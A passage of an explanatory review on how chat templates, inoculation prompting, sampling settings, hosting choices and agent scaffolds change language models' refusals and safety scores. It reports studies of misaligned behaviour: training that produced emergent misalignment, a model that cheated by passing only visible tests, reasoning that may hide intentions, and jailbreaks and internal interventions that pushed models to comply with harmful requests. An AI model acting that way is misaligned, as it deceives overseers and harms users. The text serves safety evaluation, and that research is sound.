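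The researchers tested whether the markers affect the decision, which attention alone does not show. They first built a probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether it will comply. They built it by subtracting the average state after harmful requests from the average state after harmless ones, which gives a direction from "refuse" to "comply". The probe distinguished the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy. Then they ran a harmful request, replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a harmless request, either at the message or at the closing markers, and measured how far the probe's reading moved.

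Replacing values at the markers changed the reading a lot, even when the researchers altered only a few attention heads (the units that each compute one pattern of attention). Doing the same at the message had little effect in most models. The models evidently rely more on a summary of the request, formed by the time they reach the markers, than on the request itself.

The same intervention worked on full replies. With harmless values at the markers, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as under three established attacks, and sometimes more often. The intervention requires access to the model's internal values, so someone typing into a chat window can't do it. But ordinary attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B also weakened the signs of harmfulness at the markers.

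Leong and colleagues then tried to make refusals less dependent on the template. They monitored the model for signs of harmfulness as it wrote its reply and strengthened that signal whenever they found it. Against one automated attack, this cut the success rate from 94.3% to 11.9% for Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% for Llama 3 8B. They present the method as a proof of concept because it does not change the weights, and they do not claim that every safety-trained model has the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the general idea in newer models, finding that the tokens that open the assistant's turn carry a strong safety signal in several families, including DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

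The link between this mechanism and the fine-tuning results is still a conjecture, because Leong and colleagues did not train models with one template and test them with another. Budathoki and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They measured how distillation changed each student's "refusal direction", the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. The direction's similarity to the original, where 1 means no change, was 0.97 to 0.99 after distillation without the chat template and 0.53 to 0.75 after distillation with it. They suggest that training on harmless conversations overwrites the association between the role markers and refusing. But when they removed individual parts of the template in testing, no single part consistently accounted for the damage.

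This explanation doesn't easily account for Lyu and colleagues' main result. Their plain and safety-prompt templates end with the same marker, so a change tied only to that marker should have affected both equally. But the model's internal state at the marker also depends on the text before it, including any safety prompt, so a more complicated version of the explanation may still hold, though none of these studies tests it.

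### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also deliberately use the connection between a prompt and a trained behaviour. In inoculation prompting, a developer whose training data contains an unwanted trait adds an instruction to show that trait, then removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example included a system prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered in English without the prompt, but often still in capitals.

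The technique also worked on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. A single system prompt describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this effect for three datasets. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes the bad examples less surprising, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less.

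Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, compared the technique with "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". They trained a small Qwen model on programming answers that cheated by passing only the visible test. Every inoculation prompt they tried gave better results than adding a safety instruction only in testing. Training prompts unrelated to cheating did much worse than those that asked for it, although they also created a mismatch between training and testing. The content of the training prompt therefore matters, as well as its presence.

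This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' results, because their maths data contained no harmful behaviour for a prompt to ask for. Both sets of results show that a model can learn a behaviour together with the prompt that surrounded it in training, which also means the behaviour can come back.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they tested the model with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when the model had learned from wrong answers it had written itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. This difference matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, but the experiment was small and artificial compared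 with that training.

Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, then tested it with harmless system prompts, including one that asked for a direct and honest assistant. Even when these prompts were quite different from the one used in training, they sometimes brought out misaligned answers that the original model did not give. The rates were especially high with a prompt whose wording closely resembles two lines xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025, though this does not show that Grok's training had a similar flaw. The results show that the same system prompt can be harmless with one set of weights and harmful with another.

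The problem also occurs without inoculation. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned when it had no system prompt, compared with 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

Researchers have begun looking for ways to contain these effects. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token to mark the unwanted behaviour, but misalignment still rose with every tested prompt that resembled the training prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies further training that teaches an inoculated model to respond as if the restored prompt were absent.

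A safety test without a system prompt can miss behaviour that appears when an operator adds one. The operator can't tell from the chat template which prompts to test, because the template that comes with a fine-tuned model may not be the one used to train it. Only whoever trained the model can say for certain which template and prompts they used.

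## Sampling settings: the same model refuses on one draw and complies on the next

Even with the correct weights, template and system prompt, a model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time, because the engine draws each token at random. The sampling settings affect how often this happens, and they sometimes differ between developers, engines and hosts.

### Temperature, and why one reply is not enough

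A model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The engine divides each score by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which makes likely tokens more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps.

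Suppose a reply can begin only with a refusal or with compliance, and at temperature 1 these have probabilities 0.90 and 0.10. The odds of refusal are then 9 to 1. At temperature T they become 9^(1/T) to 1.

| Temperature | Odds of refusing | Probability of refusing | Chance of at least one non-refusal in ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23 to 1 | 0.96 | 35% |
| 1.0 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 65% |
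| 1.5 | 4.3 to 1 | 0.81 | 87% |

The last column is 1 minus the probability of refusing ten times in a row. At temperature 1, an evaluator who sends the request once will probably see a refusal and record the model as safe on it, but a user who sends it ten times will probably get at least one reply that doesn't refuse. In real replies the model samples every token, so temperature doesn't change refusal rates this neatly, but the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses.

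The 65% applies to a single request that the model has a 90% chance of refusing. A 90% refusal rate across a test set could mean that every request has that chance, or that the model always refuses 90% of the requests and never refuses the rest. With ten replies per request, the model would fail at least once on about 65% of requests in the first case and 10% in the second. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the failure rate per attempt and the cumulative rate, since neither can be calculated from the other without knowing how the attempts are related.

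### Which default applies

Three other settings remove unlikely tokens from the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Min-p drops any token whose probability is below a given fraction of the most likely token's. The table lists the engines' default values, which apply when neither the operator nor the model's files set any. The defaults come from SGLang's *sampling params*, Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* and, for llama.cpp, Debian's *llama-server*.

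| Engine | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | 1.0 | off | off | off |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | off |
| llama.cpp server | 0.8 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

These differences can decide whether a model ever complies. If a model refuses with probability 0.92 and complies with probability 0.08, SGLang's fallback values leave the chance of compliance at 8%. Under Ollama's fallback values, the refusing token's probability alone exceeds the top-p limit of 0.9, so the engine discards the complying token and the model always refuses. llama.cpp's limit of 0.95 keeps both tokens, and its temperature then lowers the chance of compliance to about 4.5%.

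Normally the developer's `generation_config.json` takes precedence over these fallbacks. SGLang, like vLLM, reads that file by default, and each request can override its values. In November 2025, Teo (2025) added a similar feature to llama.cpp, which can now store sampling settings in a GGUF file. llama.cpp uses the operator's setting if there is one, then the value in the file, then its own default. The conversion program copies the developer's values into the file automatically, but files made before the change don't contain them. In April 2026, taronaeo (2026) fixed a fault that had kept *llama-server* from passing on model parameters, apparently including the sampling settings.

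Engines can also sample differently after reading the same file. If a developer sets only the temperature, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library leave most other filters off, whereas llama.cpp uses its own defaults for the rest. A reviewer of Teo's change pointed this out and suggested that llama.cpp follow the other two, but noted that this would disrupt existing users. The maker of a GGUF repository can add another settings file, which llama.cpp applies when it downloads the model directly from Hugging Face.

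Upgrading the server software can also change the sampling settings. vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, an example from an earlier release, describes a default that ignored the developer's settings file. After vLLM's server began reading that file, ywang96 (2025) traced one user's puzzling results to the values shipped with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. With top-k set to 1 and top-p to 0.001, the model could choose only one token at each step, whatever the temperature. An evaluator who compared temperatures on that server would have concluded that temperature had no effect on refusals.

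Default temperatures also differ between hosts. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* refers customers to the developer's file, which sets a temperature of 0.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Sutro's *Sampling Parameters* lists the company's own default of 0.75.

### Twenty replies to each harmful request

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how much refusals vary. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the engine's random draws) at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Every run used the model's own chat template and no system prompt. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help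 or compliance.

Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of replies that have the most common label. If a model refuses 10 times, partly helps 7 times and complies 3 times, the index is 10/20, or 0.50. A request whose replies all have the same label has an index of 1, and Larsen calls anything below 0.8 unstable. The flip rate is the share of requests whose replies don't all have the same label.

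| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Flip rates generally rose with temperature, but most requests still got the same label every time. A request counts as a flip if even one of its 20 replies gets a different label, so flip rates make the models look less consistent than the stability index does. The index's average across the four models fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.0. By this measure, 7% to 12% of requests were unstable, depending on the model.

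The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, despite the added variation. Larsen suggests that the higher temperature made replies less coherent, so they failed to help with the request. Another possible reason is that raising the temperature makes less likely replies more common, so a model that usually complies with a request becomes more likely to refuse it. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports the opposite pattern under deliberate attack, with success rates rising with temperature for most models, though by very different amounts. An operator can't assume that either result will apply to another model.

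Requests for copyrighted text contributed much of the instability. The models complied with these requests 45.9% of the time. Of the 112 that Larsen identified by keyword, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles more dangerous requests.

The labels are uncertain too. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of two of the models, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of them. But most replies were refusals, so the two would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Larsen calls that "substantial", but agreement was weakest on compliance, the label that matters most. Of the 2,915 replies Claude labelled as compliance, the Llama judge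 gave only 1,417 the same label and called 940 refusals.

Counting only replies on which both judges agreed lowered the flip rate for these two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Treating partial help as a refusal lowered the four-model average from 24.9% to 11.4%. By that stricter measure, the model complied fully on some draws and not on others for roughly one request in nine, though the judge's labels were inconsistent.

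### Rarer failures and larger models

A sample of twenty replies will usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They compared one reply at temperature 0 with 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0, and an automated judge scored them all.

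| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe after one try but not after thousands of tries. The experiment changed both the temperature and the number of tries, so it doesn't show the effect of temperature alone.

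With this many replies, even a very accurate judge can give misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if none did. Olmo's rate was 17.9%, which suggests that this judge made fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unaltered harmful requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature and also reported much higher success rates than for single replies. But its evaluation methods gave sharply different rates, and some outputs were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

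Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut based on importance sampling. They drew replies from a version of the model altered to be less safe, and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful reply that was a thousand times more likely under the altered model counted as a thousandth of a reply. This method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Using it, they also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

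Not every evaluator needs to look for failures this rare. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase in observed failures came between small and moderate numbers of samples, and concluded that a moderate number is often enough for practical purposes.

Larger models also vary between draws, although the best evidence concerns a different fault. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether a model brings a user's stored memories into conversations where they don't belong. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of cases with at least one failure rose from 7.5% with one try to 17.5% with three. It rose from 33.5% to 59.5% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and from 1.5% to 4.0% for the closed model GPT-5.2. If every case were equally likely to fail, gpt-oss-120b would have reached about 71%, so some cases must be far more likely to fail than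 others.

When *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attacks on AI agents three times, the overall success rate stayed fairly stable, and 16 of 30 risk categories had the same number of successes each time. This doesn't contradict the other results, because an overall score can stay the same while individual cases change.

### What still varies at temperature 0

The temperature formula would divide by zero at a temperature of zero, so engines take the most likely token every time instead. Outputs still varied in Larsen's tests, even though this setting should remove chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five tries for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

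The remaining variation comes largely from how servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then 4 again gives 1,000, while adding 4 and 4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. A different batch size can change the order of the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports this explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the calculation can be repeatable for any given batch and still give a user different results as the batch changes. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply builds on that token.

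Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same output. According to SGLang, a seed reproduces the same tokens only if the logits are the same, and other requests in the batch can change them slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that these shifts in probability may also affect performance above temperature 0, where they are harder to distinguish from ordinary sampling variation.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes whether a model refuses. In tests of three small models at temperature 0, automated scoring found changes on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of general-knowledge prompts. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 of the apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. A larger comparison of 15 models did not find that safety answers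 were generally more likely to change than other answers. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81.

Larsen's flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature 0 are far higher, but they count any difference among five replies, and nobody checked them by hand. Larsen's main judge also ran at temperature 1.0 and sometimes gave identical replies different labels. These inconsistent labels account for at least 9 of the 81 flips recorded for Qwen2.5 at temperature 0. Batching probably changes few refusals, though the rate in Kadadekar's larger comparison ranged from zero to 2.39% across models.

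Operators can remove this variation if they accept slower replies. Kadadekar reran 55 suspected flips on vLLM. The standard version reproduced 22, and a mode that keeps the calculation the same for every batch size reproduced none. In a September 2025 post, Thinking Machines Lab reported that the same approach gave identical output on 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B. In its speed test on the much smaller Qwen3 8B, the run time rose from 26 seconds to 55 with the first version of the code and to 42 with an improved one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a newer method, LLM-42, checks and redoes only the requests that need repeatable output, so its overhead depends on how many requests need it.

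Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's replies more repeatable and so easier to test, but not necessarily safe. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), about 5.5% of replies at temperature 0 were still failures. If a model's most likely answer to a request is harmful, it will give that answer almost every time at this setting.

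## The same open weights on different hosts: gpt-oss, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1

Many people use open-weight models by paying a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. The host chooses the engine, template and sampling settings and may add its own filters, and customers can't see most of this. Two hosts can therefore return different answers from the same model. OpenAI and Moonshot AI have published tests that look for such differences, and DeepSeek has measured how much of its own service's safety came from software outside the weights.

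### gpt-oss and the harmony format

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, trained on a conversation format called harmony, which has more parts than the Llama and Qwen formats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), harmony has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the role listed earlier. The model also assigns each message it writes to a channel: "analysis" for its reasoning, "commentary" for calls to tools such as a search engine, and "final" for the answer the user sees.

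OpenAI (2025) warns that the gpt-oss models will not work correctly without the harmony format. Most customers never deal with harmony, because they send an ordinary list of messages and the host translates it. In the OpenAI guide *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, Kundel (2025) told hosts that a mistake in this translation can cause a cascade of errors and will at least make the model worse at calling tools.

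Hosts can easily mishandle gpt-oss's reasoning. The model can call a tool partway through its reasoning, so the host has to return that reasoning along with the tool's result. Once the model has given its final answer, the host should leave that reasoning out of later turns. Hosts also had to adapt their engines to MXFP4, a fairly new format in which OpenAI stored most of the weights at about 4 bits per parameter.

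Users soon reported faults. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer using Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry described an agent that could handle a couple of tool calls but, on questions that needed five or more, sometimes returned a raw tool call as its final answer and stopped. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, another user listed places where the template in OpenAI's repository differed from the published description of harmony, mostly in tool calling. If that user was right, a host could have copied the official file exactly and still got the format wrong.

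OpenAI published two reference implementations, checked vLLM's version, and released a compatibility test. The test sends requests that should lead to tool calls, then checks that the model calls the right tool and that the reply has the right structure. A host should have no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). Kundel calls it a smoke test, which catches major faults but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

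To check their copy's accuracy, hosts can run OpenAI's own test programs for AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HealthBench (health conversations), then compare their scores with OpenAI's. Six days after the release, Kundel was referring developers to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that was running AIME and GPQA on various hosts. HealthBench covers some aspects of safety in medical advice, but none of these tests measures whether a host's copy refuses dangerous requests.

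### Protections that gpt-oss does not bring with it

OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss model card that some operators will need extra safeguards to match the "system-level protections" of its own service. It called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around these models. OpenAI also could not add protections or revoke access once people had the weights.

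The card's safety scores mostly describe the models' default behaviour. On a difficult set of realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output 95.0% of the time when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, but only 69.2% of the time when they asked about non-violent crime. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini scored 65.8% on non-violent crime, so the weakness isn't specific to gpt-oss. An operator who wants a lower failure rate on such requests has to add a filter.

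One protection trained into gpt-oss depends on how the host formats the prompt. Hosts can let customers write a developer message, which a customer could use to get around the model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss to follow the host's system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user's. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition set in the system message. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. A host that merged the system and developer messages into one role would probably weaken this protection, since the model would have no marker to tell them apart.

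If a host confuses the reasoning and final-answer channels, a user could see harmful reasoning even when the final answer is a refusal. OpenAI avoided training the models' reasoning to look harmless, because that can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. The reasoning may therefore contain harmful material or reveal the operator's private instructions, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises against showing it to users.

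### Kimi K2: comparing hosts with the developer's own service

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, designed its Kimi K2 models largely for agents, which work by calling tools. After users complained that tool calls were unreliable on some hosts, Moonshot began publishing comparisons of hosts in 2025. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service.

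The first measure is whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's copy. Moonshot summarizes this as an F1 score, which is twice the number of requests on which both copies call a tool, divided by the total number of calls from the two copies. The second measure is the share of the host's tool calls that fit the tool's schema, which specifies what information a call must contain.

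The table gives some of the 15 November 2025 results for the K2-0905 version. The vLLM row is for the engine itself, not a commercial host.

| Host or engine | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Tool calls | Calls that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | baseline | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
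| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

Moonshot's own results also vary from run to run because of random sampling. Over repeated runs, its F1 averaged 84% and was never lower than 82.71%, so Moonshot AI accepts anything above 80%. Nebius scored far below that. Its score implies that both copies called a tool on about 485 requests, only 38% of the requests on which Moonshot's copy called one. Groq's calls were all valid, but its copy also missed many. Together's copy called tools at about the right times but got more than a quarter of the calls wrong.

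Chutes was the most unusual host of the reasoning model K2 Thinking. Its copy called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's. Its F1 of 68.10% implies more than 1,700 calls on requests where Moonshot's copy made none. NovitaAI's F1 was 72.22%, just under Moonshot's 73% minimum for this model, which is much weaker evidence of a fault.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in these comparisons, since it competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own service as the standard. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also promotes the official service as better at tool calls. But Moonshot published half the test requests so that others could repeat the comparison, and several hosts matched its service on both measures.

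### Why the tool calls failed

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who ran the same test on vLLM traced much of the problem to the chat template. The first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The prompts lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the model's files explicitly declare. Kimi's files had not declared the setting that adds this marker, so vLLM dropped that setting without an error message. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending the finished text to the model, which resolved most of the failures. Moonshot then corrected its files.

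Two smaller faults involved earlier turns. When a past message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template printed the list's programming notation into the prompt. The model also copied the incorrect format of labels from earlier tool calls, and vLLM discarded the new calls because it couldn't read their labels. Moonshot's service avoids the second fault by rewriting old labels before they reach the model. That step isn't part of the weights, so each host has to add it.

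After the fixes, 1,007 of 1,325 tool calls were valid, and the F1 score rose to 83.57%, which meets Moonshot's standard. In many of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with the Enforcer, which limits the model to tokens that fit the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's 100% therefore depends on both the weights and the Enforcer, and a host could run the weights correctly and still score lower.

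### The verifier in 2026

Moonshot replaced the test with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, when it released Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores reported for K2 Thinking to incorrect sampling settings, but says further testing still showed widespread differences between hosts. The verifier first checks that the host handles these settings properly, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

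Moonshot also began giving hosts early access to new models and helping engine developers fix faults at their source, and it promised a public leaderboard. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.6* model card directs operators to the verifier. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* makes the older tool-call test available in an outside evaluation toolkit.

In July 2026 the cloud company DigitalOcean described using the verifier to prepare its Kimi K3 service. The first run returned 30 failures, 26 of them because the service did not support adding tools in the middle of a conversation, which K3 allows. DigitalOcean's software passed the new tools' definitions to the engine without checking them, and the engine ignored them. The application received no error, but the model could not use the tools. After further fixes, the service passed every test in Moonshot's suite.

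The verifier also compares the exact number of tokens in a prompt. This comparison revealed that DigitalOcean's system was adding 67 to 70 tokens of internal system messages that the customer had not written. The company traced them to how it handled K3's reasoning settings and removed them. Comparing token counts is an easy way to detect added text, but it can't reveal the text's content.

DigitalOcean's account also shows a weakness in the tool-call test, which had no cases where the right response was to call no tool. Forcing the model to call a tool every time would have fixed some malformed calls and raised the company's score, but it would have caused unnecessary calls in real conversations. DigitalOcean rejected the idea, though a less careful host could have used it to pass the test.

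### What tool-call results suggest about safety

OpenAI's and Moonshot's tests measure accuracy and tool use, so any conclusion about refusals is an inference. Some of the faults could plausibly affect refusals too. For example, omitting the assistant's opening marker removes the part of the template where much of the decision to refuse forms in the models that Leong and colleagues studied. A host that made this mistake with K2 might have weakened the model's refusals as well as its tool calls, but the vLLM test did not measure refusals.

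A wrong tool call by an agent can be a safety failure. Unnecessarily sending an email or deleting a file may do real damage, though an unnecessary search only wastes a little time. The extra calls in Chutes's results are therefore worrying, although Moonshot's figures don't show what the calls would have done. An invalid call is usually less dangerous because the software rejects it, unless the call was supposed to perform a safety check.

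High accuracy is not good evidence of safety either, because a host could match the developer's mathematics scores while leaving out a filter that doesn't affect them.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its risk-control layer

DeepSeek measured the effect of such a filter directly. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published its safety findings in *Nature* that September, as Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported. People who deployed the weights at release did not have these figures.

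DeepSeek's own service runs R1 behind what the company calls a risk-control system, which is not included in the downloadable weights. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1 (2025)*, the system compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's reply to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3's review determines whether the service withdraws the reply.

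For the main test, DeepSeek wrote 560 questions in Chinese on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm, then translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreaks, instructions designed to get past a model's refusals.

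| Model and test | Unsafe, model alone | Unsafe, with risk control | Refused, model alone | Refused, with risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| R1, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| V3, direct questions | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| V3, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

Without risk control, R1 gave unsafe replies to most jailbreaks and refused almost none. Risk control removed about two-thirds of its unsafe replies to direct questions and 95% of those to jailbreaks. With it, the service gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to direct questions, possibly because the review prompt contains a specific warning to V3 about manipulation.

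Despite the improvement, the share of replies to direct questions that were both safe and informative fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, so the system withdrew some good answers as well as bad ones. These questions were all sensitive, and the figures don't measure how often the system would withdraw an answer to an ordinary one.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how easily people can credit a model with the safety of the service around it. The paper describes R1 as performing "exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour. With the service's risk control, 6.6% of replies in that category were unsafe, but for R1 alone the figure was 28.9%, its second-worst result across the four categories.

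R1's average safety score over six public benchmarks was 95.0% with risk control and 85.9% without it. That gap comes entirely from HarmBench, where the score fell from 89.3% to 35.0%. The paper gives separate figures with and without risk control only for HarmBench, and it reuses the other five scores unchanged in the average without risk control. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench results mainly to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so the 35.0% overstates the danger from the weights in other areas.

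Without risk control, R1 scored 58.0% on HarmBench when its reasoning was hidden and 35.0% when it was included. This is some evidence for OpenAI's advice to keep raw reasoning away from users, although R1 is a different model from gpt-oss.

In a test across 50 languages, R1's safety score was 85.9% with risk control and 74.2% without it. DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, so a service that refused every question would have scored 80%, more than R1 did without risk control.

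An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology (2025)*, also found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe requests, and reported some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. DeepSeek argues that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because local copies lack risk control. That can't fully explain R1's result, because Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 72B gave unsafe replies to 29.7% of the jailbreaks, about the same as GPT-4o (30.4%), which was tested with any external safeguards OpenAI had in place. R1's training must account for much of its 85.9% unsafe rate.

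The figures without risk control apply to anyone running the R1 weights alone. DeepSeek recommends that operators build a similar risk control system and adapt its standards to their needs. They can start with the review prompt, which the paper prints in full, and V3, whose weights are public, but they need their own list of keywords.

DeepSeek compared two versions of its own service, not independent hosts. A tester would have to send the same harmful requests to each host of a model to find out whether the hosts differ in safety. Even then, a faulty copy could go unnoticed, because a strong filter can produce a high refusal rate even if the model behind it hardly ever refuses. Statistical tests can help show whether two hosts are running the same model, but a customer also needs the host to disclose its filters to know where the refusals come from.

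## Agent scaffolds: a test of six models in four configurations

A scaffold can turn one user message into several model calls, each with its own instructions, and then combine the replies. Every call passes through the chat template, so a poisoned template would reach all of them. The scaffold also determines how much of the user's message each call contains. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), first posted in March and revised in October, measured how scaffolds affect safety scores.

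### The scaffolds and the benchmarks

Gringras tested the models first in direct use, where a model answers each question in a single call, and then put the same questions through three scaffolds.

In ReAct, the model writes down its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. In this study, the model had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the text of the prompt, and it used a tool in about a quarter of runs.

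The multi-agent scaffold uses two copies of the same model. One answers the question and the other criticizes the answer, looking mainly for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy can then revise its answer once.

Map-reduce splits a task among separate model calls. The model first breaks the question into sub-questions. Each worker call then answers one sub-question without seeing the original question. A final call, the reducer, writes the reply using the original question and the workers' answers.

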